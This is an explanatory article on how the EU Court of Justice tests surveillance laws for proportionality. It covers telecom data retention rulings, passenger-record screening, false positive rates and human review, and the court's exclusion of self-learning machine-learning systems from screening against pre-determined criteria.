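# The EU Court of Justice on surveillance: proportionality and the limits on automated and self-learning systems

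## How the Court of Justice tests surveillance laws

On 21 June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that authorities who screen air passengers against "pre-determined criteria" may not use self-learning systems, meaning software that can change its own assessment process, criteria or weights without human intervention or review. One of its reasons was that it might be impossible to tell why such software had picked out a particular passenger, who would then find it hard to challenge the result in court.

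*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) concerned the PNR Directive of 2016, which requires airlines to send the booking record of every passenger flying into or out of the EU to a national Passenger Information Unit. The unit checks the records automatically for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The Court based its ruling on self-learning software on the wording of the directive, but it interpreted the whole directive in light of a general test for surveillance laws. It had been developing that test since 2014, mostly in cases about telephone and internet records.

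### How cases reach the Court

Most of these disputes start when someone sues a government in a national court. If that court cannot decide the case without knowing what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid, it sends its questions to the Court of Justice, a step called a reference for a preliminary ruling. The Court answers the questions, and the national court then decides the dispute, following that answer. The answer also binds other national courts that face the same issue, as the Court's press office explains in *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Before the judges decide, an Advocate General, who is a member of the Court, may propose a solution in an Opinion that does not bind them.

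A claimant needs very little to start a case that reaches the Court of Justice. On 11 August 2006 the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged Ireland's rules on keeping telephone records in the Irish High Court. Its stake was a mobile phone, registered that June, which it had used since. In Austria the government of Carinthia, two named individuals and 11,128 other applicants brought similar actions. The Irish and Austrian courts both asked the Court of Justice whether the EU directive behind the national rules was valid, and it answered them together in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), nearly eight years after the Irish action began. *Ligue des droits humains* reached the Court in the same way. The Belgian association of that name challenged Belgium's passenger data law before the Belgian Constitutional Court, which referred ten questions to the Court of Justice in October 2019.

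### The rights and the test

The Court tests surveillance laws against the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which binds the EU and also binds member states when they apply EU law. Article 7 protects private and family life, the home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data and allows processing only for specified purposes and with consent or another basis in law. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court. Article 52(1) sets the conditions under which a law may limit any of these rights.

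The Court readily finds an interference, meaning a collection, retention, transfer or analysis of personal data that limits a Charter right and so needs justification. Giving data to a public authority is an interference regardless of what the authority then does with them. The data need not be sensitive, and nobody need have suffered inconvenience. Practically every surveillance law therefore interferes with Articles 7 and 8, and the main dispute is whether the interference is justified.

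Paragraphs 112 to 118 of *Ligue des droits humains* state the test for justification concisely. *Digital Rights Ireland* illustrates it best, because the law at issue passed most of the steps and the Court still declared it invalid. That law, the Data Retention Directive of 2006, required telephone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data on all their customers for between six months and two years. Such data show who communicated with whom, when, how and from where, but not the content.

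A limit on the right must first have a basis in law, and the act that permits the interference must itself define its scope. The legislature may use wording open enough to adapt to changing circumstances, and the Court may interpret that wording narrowly instead of annulling the act. In 2022 it did this with several provisions of the PNR Directive.

Next, the law must respect the essence of the right. A law that empties the right of its substance is invalid whatever its aim, but the Court has been reluctant to find that a law does this. In *Digital Rights Ireland* it held that data retention left the essence of Article 7 intact because the companies did not keep the content of communications, and the essence of Article 8 intact because the directive contained some rules on data security. In 2022 it reasoned similarly that passenger records reveal only certain aspects of a person's life, chiefly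 their air travel.

The law must also pursue an objective of general interest, such as fighting terrorism and serious crime, and it must be suitable, meaning able to contribute to that objective. A measure can evidently be suitable even if it works rather badly. The Austrian applicants and the Portuguese government pointed out that some means of communication fell outside the directive or allowed anonymity, so people could avoid leaving a trail. The Court accepted that this made retention less effective, but not that it made it unsuitable. It took the same view of passenger screening in 2022, despite a high rate of false positives, which are hits on people who turn out to give no ground for suspicion.

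The next test is strict necessity, which requires that a limit on privacy or data protection go no further than is indispensable to its aim. This test decides nearly all the cases. EU legislatures normally have some discretion in deciding what is necessary, but in 2014 the Court held that an interference as wide and serious as the one before it reduced that discretion and called for strict review. A law that interferes so deeply must lay down clear and precise rules on its scope and application, give people minimum safeguards against abuse, and rest on objective criteria that connect the data with the aim.

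Finally, the Court weighs the seriousness of the interference against the importance of the aim. An aim that justifies a slight interference may not justify a serious one, however carefully the legislature has drafted the rules. In practice, the Court does not always separate this weighing from the question of strict necessity, and much of its reasoning about blanket data retention applies to both.

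### Why the Data Retention Directive fell

The directive failed the strict necessity test for many reasons. It covered every subscriber and every means of electronic communication, which the Court observed meant practically the entire European population. It applied to people even when no evidence linked them, directly or indirectly, to serious crime, and it made no exception for people bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers. It was not limited to a particular period, area or group of likely suspects.

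The directive's rules on access, retention and security were also inadequate. It left each member state to define "serious crime" and did not require a court or an independent authority to review access in advance. It set the retention period without distinguishing between kinds of data according to their usefulness. Companies could consider cost when deciding how well to protect the records, did not have to destroy them irreversibly when the retention period ended, and could store them outside the EU, where control by an independent supervisor was not assured. The Court declared the whole directive invalid.

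Paragraphs 54 and 55 of the judgment matter most for automated systems. The Court held there that safeguards are needed all the more where a law subjects personal data to automatic processing and where there is a significant risk of unlawful access. The 2022 restatement omits the risk of unlawful access, so automated processing is enough by itself to raise the standard. The Court added that this applies especially where the data may reveal sensitive information.

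### From EU law to national law

The annulment removed the EU-level duty to retain data but left national laws in force, and it was not quite clear what the Court had condemned. The Court had listed so many defects that a government could hope to keep blanket retention by tightening the rules on access and security.

In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016), the Court ruled that member states may not require general and indiscriminate data retention to fight crime. The Swedish law required companies to keep all traffic and location data of all users, continuously and without exception. The Charter applied because a 2002 EU directive on privacy in electronic communications makes such data confidential. Article 15(1) of the directive lets member states depart from confidentiality only for a closed list of purposes and only in keeping with fundamental rights. The Court reasoned that retention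 must therefore remain an exception, whereas the Swedish law made it the rule.

The Court also explained that records without content, taken together, show where people live, where they go every day and whom they know. They can be used to build a profile no less sensitive than what people said on the telephone. Only the fight against serious crime could justify such a grave interference, and even that aim could not justify general and indiscriminate retention, which covers everyone without requiring any link between the person and a threat or crime. The Court reached this conclusion from the breadth of the law alone, before it turned to the rules on access, so better safeguards could not make such retention lawful.

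Governments can still use targeted retention, which means ordering companies to keep data on a narrower group if objective evidence suggests at least an indirect link with serious crime. They may define the group by location, covering places with a high risk of such offences. How much this limits retention depends on who chooses the areas. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, object that the criteria in Belgium's "targeted" law cover almost the entire country. The Belgian Constitutional Court upheld that part of the law in 2024, so the Court of Justice has not had the chance to examine it.

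### Surveillance by a foreign state

The Charter does not bind the United States, but it binds the European Commission when the Commission decides that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there. The Court has therefore considered American surveillance when reviewing such decisions. It struck down one, Safe Harbor, in 2015, and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, in the judgment known as *Schrems II* (C-311/18). According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the Court did so because American surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress.

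*Schrems II* emphasised redress. Even if a surveillance regime satisfies Articles 7 and 8, which concern what the state may do with the data, it can fail under Article 47, which concerns what a person can do about it. The judgment also affected the first step of the test. In 2022 the Court cited it for the point that asking whether a law defines the limits of the interference it permits is largely the same as asking whether its rules are clear and precise enough to be proportionate.

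The current arrangement, the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, has so far survived legal challenge. On 3 September 2025, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected a request to annul it from Philippe Latombe, a member of the French National Assembly. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the judges held that bulk collection of data does not need prior authorisation if it is subject to judicial review afterwards, and that the American Data Protection Review Court provides that review.

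This is in some tension with *Digital Rights Ireland*, where the lack of prior review counted heavily against the directive, although the Court was discussing police access to records held by companies, not collection by intelligence services. The Court of Justice may have to decide how much that difference matters. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (C-703/25 P; *Official Journal of the European Union*, 2025), asking it to set the judgment aside and annul the framework. The Court has not yet ruled, and the framework remains in force in the meantime.

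### National security and the scale of aims

French and Belgian courts sent the next set of questions, and both countries emphasised the threat of terrorism. The Court softened its position in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020). A member state may order companies to keep all users' traffic and location data for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists and that the authorities respect the conditions. States facing the same kind of threat may also run automated analysis on all users' data, subject to similar review.

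The Court still requires a connection between the data and the aim, but it held that the threat itself can supply this connection, even though most of the people covered have nothing to do with the threat. Organised crime cannot do the same because, as the Court repeated in *Ligue des droits humains*, threats to national security differ in nature and gravity from the general and permanent risk of serious crime. The permanence of that risk matters because an emergency power that crime could trigger would never lapse.

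The Court allows a state to renew a retention order for as long as the threat to national security persists, and such threats may not end. According to Berthélémy and Lund, retention on this ground has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark.

The 2020 judgment also set different retention rules for different kinds of data. Civil identity data, such as a subscriber's name and address, reveal little about how a person lives, so the law may require companies to keep them for everyone, even to fight ordinary crime. Source IP addresses, the numbers that identify the internet connection a communication comes from, reveal more. The Court allowed blanket retention of them only to protect national security, fight serious crime and prevent serious threats to public security.

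### The loosening since 2024

A French system for policing online copyright soon proved hard to reconcile with that grading. Hadopi, the agency that ran it, sent internet providers several million automated requests a year for the identities behind IP addresses, according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI*. Illegal file-sharing is not serious crime, and EDRi notes in *A complete U-turn in jurisprudence* that under the 2020 judgment, authorities may use retained traffic data only for the purposes that justified keeping them. The system therefore looked unlawful, but Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed widening the grounds for keeping IP addresses.

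The Court's judgment of 30 April 2024 (C-470/21) went in that direction by accepting blanket retention of source IP addresses to fight crime in general, provided that national law requires them to be kept in watertight separation from other data. The Court reasoned that this separation prevents anyone from combining the addresses with other records into a profile, so the interference is no longer serious. Berthélémy and Lund report that the Court justified the change by citing what they call the "alleged" risk that suspects of online crime would otherwise systematically escape identification.

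With this change the case law permits the following:

| Aim | Retention covering everyone | Narrower retention |
|---|---|---|
| National security | All traffic and location data, for a limited and renewable period, during a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable; source IP addresses for a limited period; civil identity data | Targeted retention by group or area; orders to preserve data that a company already holds |
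| Serious crime | Source IP addresses for a limited period; civil identity data | Targeted retention by group or area; orders to preserve data that a company already holds |
| Crime in general | Civil identity data; since 2024, source IP addresses under watertight separation | No retention of traffic and location data that amounts to a serious interference |

On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Szpunar proposed loosening the limits on retaining everyone's data. His Opinion in *Académie Fiscale and Others* (C-661/24) concerns a Belgian law of 2022 under which companies retain traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of their networks and security breaches. According to the Court's press release, he would extend the reasoning of the 2024 judgment from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. States could then require blanket retention for any purpose listed in the 2002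 directive, including fighting ordinary crime. Companies would have to keep the categories of data separate throughout, so that nobody could combine them or draw precise conclusions about people's private lives, and retention would still have to be limited to what is strictly necessary. In his view, the Belgian law fails even this looser test because it requires no real separation and, in some circumstances, lets companies decide what to keep and for how long.

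His reasons are partly practical. He argues that the present case law forces companies to hold several overlapping sets of records, one for each aim, which burdens them and increases the chances of a leak or misuse. Berthélémy and Lund, who write for EDRi and the Danish association IT-Pol, accept that the rules have become hard to apply but blame the exceptions that the Court has added since 2020. Withdrawing those exceptions could simplify the law just as well. They also point out that the Court has always treated retention and access as separate interferences, so whether anyone ever looks at the data does not matter when judging retention.

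Both sides may be right on the practical point, since either course would leave companies with fewer sets of records. But separation may not work as well for location data as it did for IP addresses. An IP address on its own reveals fairly little, while a long record of a phone's location is enough to show where its owner sleeps and works. In 2016 the Court named homes and daily movements among the things that made retention so serious. Szpunar's own condition, that nobody be able to draw precise conclusions, would be hard to meet for such records however well a company kept them separate from other data.

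Separation also does not provide the link between person and crime that the Court found missing in *Tele2 Sverige*. His proposal works only if an interference that is no longer serious does not require that link, as is already the case for retention of civil identity data. The judges began their deliberations in September, and on 20 November 2026 Berthélémy and Lund were still urging them to reject the proposal. The Court has not yet given judgment.

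## What the Court requires of automated analysis

When a state searches the records of all air passengers for people who look suspicious, the Court treats the search as a separate interference from storing the records. It explained why in Opinion 1/15 (2017), after the European Parliament asked whether a planned agreement with Canada was compatible with the Charter. The agreement would have given Canada the PNR data (the airlines' booking information) of everyone flying between the EU and Canada. Unlike an Advocate General's Opinion, Opinion 1/15 is a ruling by the Court itself.

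The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that Canada would analyse passengers' booking records before each plane landed, using models and criteria fixed in advance and checks against other databases. This analysis could reveal details of passengers' private lives that the records alone did not. It could also lead to extra checks at the border, and then to binding decisions about people whom the authorities had no individual reason to suspect.

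How far automated analysis intrudes depends mainly on the models, criteria and databases it uses. An authority can check a booking record against a list of stolen passports, or use it to guess whether the traveller is a smuggler. In paragraph 172, the Court therefore required models and criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, so that they pick out people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious transnational crime. It also required the databases to be reliable, up to date and limited to those Canada used against such crimes.

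The Court also assumed that the analysis would produce errors, because it applies general models to unverified data. The French government and the European Commission conceded this at the hearing. The Court therefore required a person to re-examine every positive result before Canada took any measure against a passenger. It also required the EU and Canada to check, in their joint reviews of the agreement, that the models and databases were still reliable and current.

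The EU could not conclude the agreement with Canada as drafted, partly because it allowed the transfer of sensitive data, such as information revealing religion or health. But the Court accepted the screening of all passengers, reasoning that dangerous travellers could use an exemption for certain groups or regions to avoid the check.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court applied similar requirements to telephone and internet data. French law allowed the authorities to require communications companies to run automated analysis on their networks to detect possible terrorist threats. The analysis covered every user's data. The Court allowed this only in the kind of national security emergency that also permits blanket retention, for a limited time and with binding review. The 2017 rules on reliable criteria and human re-examination also apply.

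States may screen passengers on flights into and out of the EU without such an emergency, and they may do so to fight serious crime as well. The Court has not compared the two regimes to explain the difference, but its reasoning suggests two grounds. People who cross an external border must expect checks anyway, and booking records reveal less about a person's life than records of everyone they contact.

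### How passenger screening works

The PNR Directive sets up a similar system within the EU. Airlines send their booking records to the national Passenger Information Unit 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive (SWD(2020) 128). The records include names, itineraries, contact and payment details, baggage and the other people on the same booking. Airlines pass on only what they already collect for their own business.

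The unit's software then checks each record against databases, pre-determined criteria, or both. The databases include the Schengen Information System, through which European states share alerts on people and objects. The criteria are search rules fixed before the screening. The Commission gives the example of a passenger who buys a ticket at the last moment, pays in cash and flies on a route that drug traffickers often use.

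Unlike databases, which help the authorities find people they already know about, criteria can pick out people they have never heard of. In one case that member states reported to the Commission, a previously unknown passenger carrying four kilograms of heroin matched criteria that a unit had written after arresting other drug smugglers.

A member of the unit's staff must individually review each positive result, called a hit, before the unit may pass the data to the police, customs or another competent authority. That authority decides whether to act, for example by stopping the passenger on arrival. It may not take a decision that significantly affects someone on the basis of the automated result alone.

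Police can also request records after the flight in specific cases. The Court held that a court or an independent authority must normally approve these requests in advance. The unit cannot approve them itself because it is too closely linked to the authorities that make them.

The Court described the interference as "undeniably serious" but upheld the directive by reading it narrowly. A state may screen all flights within the EU only for a limited time and only while it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat; otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. The unit may keep a passenger's data for six months, and for the full five years only if there is objective evidence of a risk. The offences the authorities look for must also have at least an indirect link with air travel.

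### Limits on databases and criteria

The directive allows units to check passenger data against "relevant" databases, "including" those on people or objects that the authorities are looking for. The Court found the word "relevant" too vague. It could allow a unit to check booking data against the files of intelligence services or private companies and build a detailed profile of people just because they planned to fly. The Court therefore limited units to databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert. The rules for entering someone in these databases must be objective and non-discriminatory, and the authorities must use the databases to fight terrorism or serious crime connected with air travel.

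Criteria may never be based on a passenger's race, ethnicity, religion or other beliefs, politics, trade union membership, health or sexuality. The Court held that this ban also covers indirect discrimination, so a rule in neutral language is unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. For example, a rule that flagged everyone returning from a certain place of pilgrimage would fall mostly on members of one faith, even without mentioning religion.

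Indirect discrimination is hard to detect. National authorities told the Commission that their systems block or delete sensitive data, and the Commission concluded that nobody could design criteria based on such data. That may prevent direct discrimination, but the records still contain destinations and nationalities, which can indicate religion or ethnic origin. Deleting the sensitive data may also make indirect discrimination harder to detect, since a unit that does not know its passengers' religion cannot easily count how often its rules flag members of each faith. The Commission also found that four member states had failed to write the ban on discriminatory criteria correctly into national law.

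The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. The Court agreed with the German government that the criteria can describe how people prepare for and make a journey, if the authorities have found in their experience that such behaviour is linked to crime. The criteria must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. For example, a rule on last-minute tickets might exclude families with small children.

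Units must regularly revise their criteria and use what they learn to reduce false positives. To do this well, they need to know what happened to the passengers they reported. The Commission found that the police in some member states told them little, citing confidentiality, data protection and open investigations. These units know which hits their own staff rejected, but may never find out whether the passengers they reported had done anything wrong.

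### How often the screening is wrong

According to paragraph 106 of *Ligue des droits humains*, individual review cleared at least five out of six people whom the software had flagged in 2018 and 2019. The Court relied on the Commission's working document, which gives the following rates as shares of all passengers whose data the units collected. The last column is calculated from the other two.

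| Year | Flagged by software | Passed on or confirmed after review | Share of flagged passengers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | About 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | About 81% |

The Court's figure of "at least" five out of six, or 83%, is slightly too high for 2019. The real error rate may well be higher than the table shows, since some of the people reviewers refer onward will also turn out to be innocent.

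The Commission cited the same figures as evidence that the screening is well targeted, because more than 99% of passengers never produce a hit. But that percentage is a poor measure of how much suspicion a hit justifies. The Commission also warned that the statistics are unsuitable for hard quantitative analysis because member states do not compile them in a standard way. The published rates combine database hits with hits from criteria, so they do not show how well the criteria work on their own.

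National figures vary widely. EDRi cites an official Austrian reply covering February to 14 May 2019, when the unit was just starting up. The unit received 7,633,867 records and had about 490 hits a day, but only 51 confirmed matches. If the daily average held throughout, staff confirmed fewer than one hit in 500. That rate is so far below the European one that the two sets of figures probably measure different things.

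According to *Passenger data at German police* (2021), hits in Germany in 2020 included 460 people who were the subject of arrest requests and 457 who were wanted for "discreet checks", in which the police secretly learn a person's route and companions. About 10% of hits, or 321, led to open checks or searches. The other 90% may still have been correct, since a discreet check is supposed to go unnoticed.

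Even very accurate software will produce mostly false positives if the people it is looking for are rare. In an invented example, 10 million passengers include 100 real targets, and the software detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 99 targets but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one hit in 100 is correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave about ten innocent people flagged for every target found.

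Real targets may be about as rare as this. In the Canadian case, the Commission told the Court that PNR data had helped lead to 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year, or about one in 157,000. The arrest figure excludes offenders the system missed, so the true proportion is unknown. Database searches also cover a wider range of people, including many the police only want to observe, which may help explain why European reviewers confirm far more than one hit in 100.

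### Whether human review can correct the errors

The Court found the screening suitable despite these errors because the screening had already identified passengers who posed a risk. But in paragraph 124 the Court added that suitability essentially depends on individual human review working properly. This review protects innocent passengers and is part of the reason the law may permit the screening.

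Reviewers may not be able to do this task well. They may trust the software because they assume it has detected something they cannot see, or because they fear being blamed for letting a terrorist through. Their own prejudices may also make a hit more convincing when the passenger has a foreign name. Conversely, after hundreds of false alarms, they may stop looking carefully and dismiss a real target.

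Small lapses would matter. If the reviewers in the invented example recognised all 99 targets but wrongly confirmed 1% of the false hits, they would report about 100 innocent people to the police, slightly more than the number of targets. If they deferred to the software on 10% of the false hits, they would report about 1,000.

In the European figures, reviewers clear more than four out of five of the people the software flags, so they do not simply approve its results. But many of these cases may be easy. The Commission's own example of a false positive is a passenger who has the same name as someone on a watch list, which a reviewer can often settle by checking the date of birth. A hit from criteria is harder to judge. The passenger may really have paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a suspicious route, and the reviewer has to decide whether this justifies suspicion. Because the published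 figures do not separate the two kinds of hit, a high overall clearance rate cannot show that review works for hits from criteria.

The Court requires member states to lay down clear rules to guide reviewers, and each unit must have objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns a possible offender and whether the screening has discriminated. The unit must document its reviews. It may not report a passenger if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to think that the result is discriminatory. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

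The last of these rules protects a passenger only if the reviewer rejects the hit. If the reviewer confirms a wrong hit, the police have two matching conclusions and less reason to doubt either. Written standards can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to give reasons that do not depend on the hit. Their effect will depend on which standards each unit adopts and whether staff have enough time to apply them. The Court said that units and their supervisors need adequate staff and equipment, but it did not set an error rate above which the screening would be unsuitable.

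A review also cannot undo the interference that has already taken place. Someone must look closely at a passenger's data before clearing them. At the 2019 rate, this would happen to about 59,000 out of every 10 million passengers.

### What passengers and courts can find out

In paragraph 210, the Court held that the authorities must enable the person concerned to understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that he or she can decide whether to challenge the decision in court. At this stage the authorities do not have to disclose the criteria or programs themselves. The same applies to the standards that reviewers use.

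Once the case is in court, paragraph 211 also requires that the judges be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision, including the criteria and the operation of the programs that apply them. The person concerned must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. This exception could matter a great deal in terrorism cases, where states have the most reason to keep their methods secret.

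People who do not know that the software flagged them can make little use of these rights. A passenger whom a reviewer clears may never hear about the flag, and someone under a discreet check is not meant to know. They depend mainly on supervision by others. Each unit has a data protection officer, who must have access to the criteria and databases, which an independent national authority can also inspect. The Commission observed that officers are likely to be more independent if they are neither on the unit's staff nor subordinate to its head. It also found that four member states did not explicitly allow their officers to refer unlawful processing to the national authority.

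Judges and supervisors can do this work only if they can find out why the software flagged someone. This is fairly simple with a written search rule, because they can compare the rule with the booking record and see what matched.

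## Pre-determined criteria and the exclusion of self-learning systems

That comparison may be impossible if the software derived its own patterns from past cases. Whether a unit may use such software depends on how the software learns and whether it keeps changing once in use.

A hand-written rule involves no learning. An officer writes down the conditions, such as the cash payment, last-minute ticket and smuggling route in the Commission's example, and the program flags every record that meets all of them.

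Developers train a machine-learning model on many past cases whose outcome they know, such as the bookings of convicted smugglers and of ordinary travellers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how much each detail of a booking counts, until the model tells the two groups apart reasonably well. The developers may then freeze the model, so that it applies the same weights to every passenger until they replace it, or let it keep adjusting its weights during use as new bookings and outcomes come in. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), explains that many models keep adjusting because they would otherwise soon be out of date. But constant updating also makes it hard for people to keep track of how the model works.

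Before the ruling, many people expected Passenger Information Units to use machine learning. The legal researcher Christian Thönnes (2021) wrote that academics, policy papers and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German campaign group he had worked for, generally discussed pre-determined criteria as a likely product of self-learning algorithms.

### What paragraph 194 excludes

The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". According to the Court, this rules out artificial intelligence in "self-learning systems ('machine learning')", which it describes as "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", in particular the criteria that produce the result and their weighting.

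The sentence is ambiguous because the Court treats self-learning systems and machine learning as the same thing, while engineers also use "machine learning" for models frozen after training. If the words after "capable of" describe machine learning in general, the Court excluded all of it based on a mistaken view of how it works. If those words specify which kind of machine learning the Court meant, the exclusion does not cover frozen models.

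The Court cites point 228 of Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella's Opinion of January 2022, which put more weight on transparency. Rotenberg (2022), in a newsletter of the European Law Institute, quotes the Opinion as saying that algorithms "must function transparently" and that their results must be traceable. The Court's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-817/19 Ligue des droits humains* (2022), similarly says that units may not use machine-learning systems, because these do not let anyone ascertain why the algorithm produced a hit.

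Thönnes (2022), in *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance*, read point 228 as excluding at least some machine learning, but objected that nothing in the directive's text supported this exclusion. He thought the exclusion was vaguely based on a "système de garanties" (system of safeguards), and that the whole point of collecting so much passenger data was to use artificial intelligence on it.

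The judgment is less open to this objection, because the Court starts from the word "pre-determined" in the directive and brings in opacity afterwards. The change of emphasis also affects which software is unlawful. A requirement of traceability would exclude any program whose hits nobody can explain, even if the program never changes, whereas paragraph 194 is about programs that change.

### The argument from the word "pre-determined"

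The Court states its textual argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it needs four steps:

1. A unit may screen passengers only against databases or pre-determined criteria.
2. Criteria are pre-determined only if people settle them before the screening and control any later change.
3. A self-learning system can change its criteria and their weights without that control.
4. A unit therefore may not screen passengers with a self-learning system.

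In paragraph 180, the Court tells member states not to rely on screening methods that the directive does not expressly mention, which supports the starting point. The requirement of human control is harder to derive from the word "pre-determined", which could simply mean "fixed earlier". Even a model that updates every second has fixed weights when it processes a particular booking. Article 6(4) of the directive offers better support, although the Court does not cite it on this point. It makes the units responsible for setting and regularly reviewing the criteria, in cooperation with the police and other competent authorities, and the units no longer set the criteria if software rewrites them unsupervised.

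One might object that the Court requires something very like learning. Under paragraph 201, units must update their criteria in light of experience to reduce false positives. A self-learning system does much the same when it compares its predictions with outcomes and adjusts its weights.

But paragraph 201 also requires updates to follow changes in the circumstances that justified the criteria, so someone has to know what the justification was. A training procedure changes a weight because the change improves the predictions, whether or not anyone can explain why. The objection does show that the Court does not rule out feedback as such. A unit could use a statistical program to find which criteria cause the most false positives, as long as officers decide what to change. This will be slower than automatic updating, and smugglers may change their habits in the meantime.

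### The argument from opacity

Paragraph 195 adds an argument about what happens after a hit:

1. Staff must review every hit, and supervisors and courts must be able to check that the screening is lawful.
2. They can do this properly only if they can find out why the program flagged the passenger.
3. With artificial intelligence, this might be impossible.
4. Its use may therefore make the review pointless and deprive passengers of the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees.

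Reviewers need an explanation of the software's result more for some purposes than for others. A reviewer who does not know why the software flagged a passenger can still check whether anything in the booking is suspicious. But discrimination rarely shows in a single booking. To detect it, the reviewer may need to know whether a destination counted against the passenger because it served as a proxy for religion. This may be why the Court singled out challenges to discriminatory results.

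Gerards agrees that learned models make such proxies hard to find, but she doubts that people do better. Officers who build profiles from experience are prone to stereotypes, so the ruling may replace one risk of discrimination with another. She also thinks it is not obvious that human profiling produces fewer errors. She would have preferred the Court to allow machine learning, provided that safeguards against discrimination were built into the programming and training. Her objection gives good reason not to assume that hand-written criteria are fair. It is weaker against the argument from opacity, because a judge can read a prejudiced rule and hold it unlawful.

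This holds even if the authorities keep the rule secret from the public, because a court can still demand to see the rule. It cannot obtain an explanation that nobody has. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finnish law, for example, treats the detailed workings of the screening software as secret.

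The Court's claim about artificial intelligence is too general. It treats the technology itself as opaque, although some learned models are easy to interpret. François Biltgen, one of the judges in the case, described "advanced automated technologies" in much the same way in his speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (2024). He restated the exclusion but did not settle how far it goes.

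Suppose a training procedure produces a points system. It gives three points for paying cash, two for buying the ticket on the day of departure and two for flying on a listed route, and it deducts three for travelling with children. A score of six or more is a hit. A passenger who pays cash for a same-day ticket on a listed route scores seven and gets a hit, while one who does the same with children scores four and does not. Anyone can check these results by adding up the points, whereas a neural network may combine the same details through millions of weights that mean nothing to a reader individually.

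The Court's two arguments can therefore give different results. Paragraph 194 would exclude a points system that rewrote its own weights every night, even though people could read those weights. A neural network whose weights are fixed after training does not change in use, but its hits may be impossible to explain.

### How scholars read the exclusion

Elif Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, reads the two paragraphs as a "de facto ban" on machine learning, but only to the extent that the systems fail to guarantee an effective remedy. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, argues that the Court did not prohibit self-learning algorithms as such, only those that can change their criteria without human involvement "and/or" are too opaque for a court to review. That may cover most of the software available in 2022, but future systems might give satisfactory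 reasons, and some methods combine learning with human intervention. Thönnes regards this as a loophole that security agencies could exploit.

Wernick and colleagues likewise think that explainable self-learning systems could comply if people can intervene in them and assess them. Gerards finds the passage "rather ambiguous" but reads it as allowing machine learning only under very strict conditions. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula say that the exact scope is debatable and that only the demand for meaningful human intervention is clear.

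The disagreement is partly about technology. Kuşkonmaz accepts that developers can in principle build an interpretable model, one whose workings people can follow, but doubts they can do so for a system that looks for unknown patterns in data as varied as booking records, especially if it keeps updating. She also warns that a mathematical account of a model may not be the explanation the law requires. In paragraph 210 the Court relied on an earlier judgment about visa refusals, from which she infers that the authorities must explain how the system reached the particular decision as well as how it works in general. If software could reliably provide these explanations, little of the ban she describes would remain.

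Thönnes gives "supervised learning" as one example of human involvement, but the term means only that people supplied the correct answers during training. They may never have examined the resulting weights.

His "and/or" leaves open whether a system must be both opaque and able to change without supervision to be unlawful. Wernick and colleagues treat either as enough. The judgment supports them on unsupervised change, which paragraph 194 excludes without mentioning opacity. It is less clear that opacity alone is enough. Paragraph 195 concerns "such technology", which seems to refer to the self-learning systems in paragraph 194, and the Court says only that problems "might" or "may" arise. But the duties to review hits and provide a remedy apply to every program a unit uses, so using an opaque model can breach them even if paragraph 194 does not cover it.

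### Hard cases

The Court directly settled only the two extreme cases, a hand-written rule and a model that modifies itself without human supervision. The other results in the table are inferences from its reasoning.

| Screening method | Were criteria and weights fixed beforehand? | Who can change them? | Can anyone explain a hit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Yes | The unit's officers | Yes | Lawful if it meets the other conditions (Court) |
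| Rule found by machine learning and adopted by an officer | Yes, from adoption | The unit's officers | Yes as to what matched, but perhaps not why it is suspicious | Probably lawful if the officer can justify the rule (inference) |
| Scoring formula with known weights | Yes | The unit's officers | Yes | Probably lawful (inference) |
| Frozen neural network | Yes, but training chose the weights | Developers, by replacing the model | Often not | Probably unlawful unless the unit can explain each hit (inference) |
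| The same network, retrained monthly with human sign-off | Yes, between versions | The training procedure, subject to approval | Often not | Probably unlawful for the same reason (inference) |
| Continuously updating model without human review | No | The model itself | Often not | Unlawful (Court) |
| Language model applying written criteria | The written criteria are, but their application depends on the model | Officers change the text; the supplier may change the model | The model can state a reason, which may be wrong | Doubtful (inference) |

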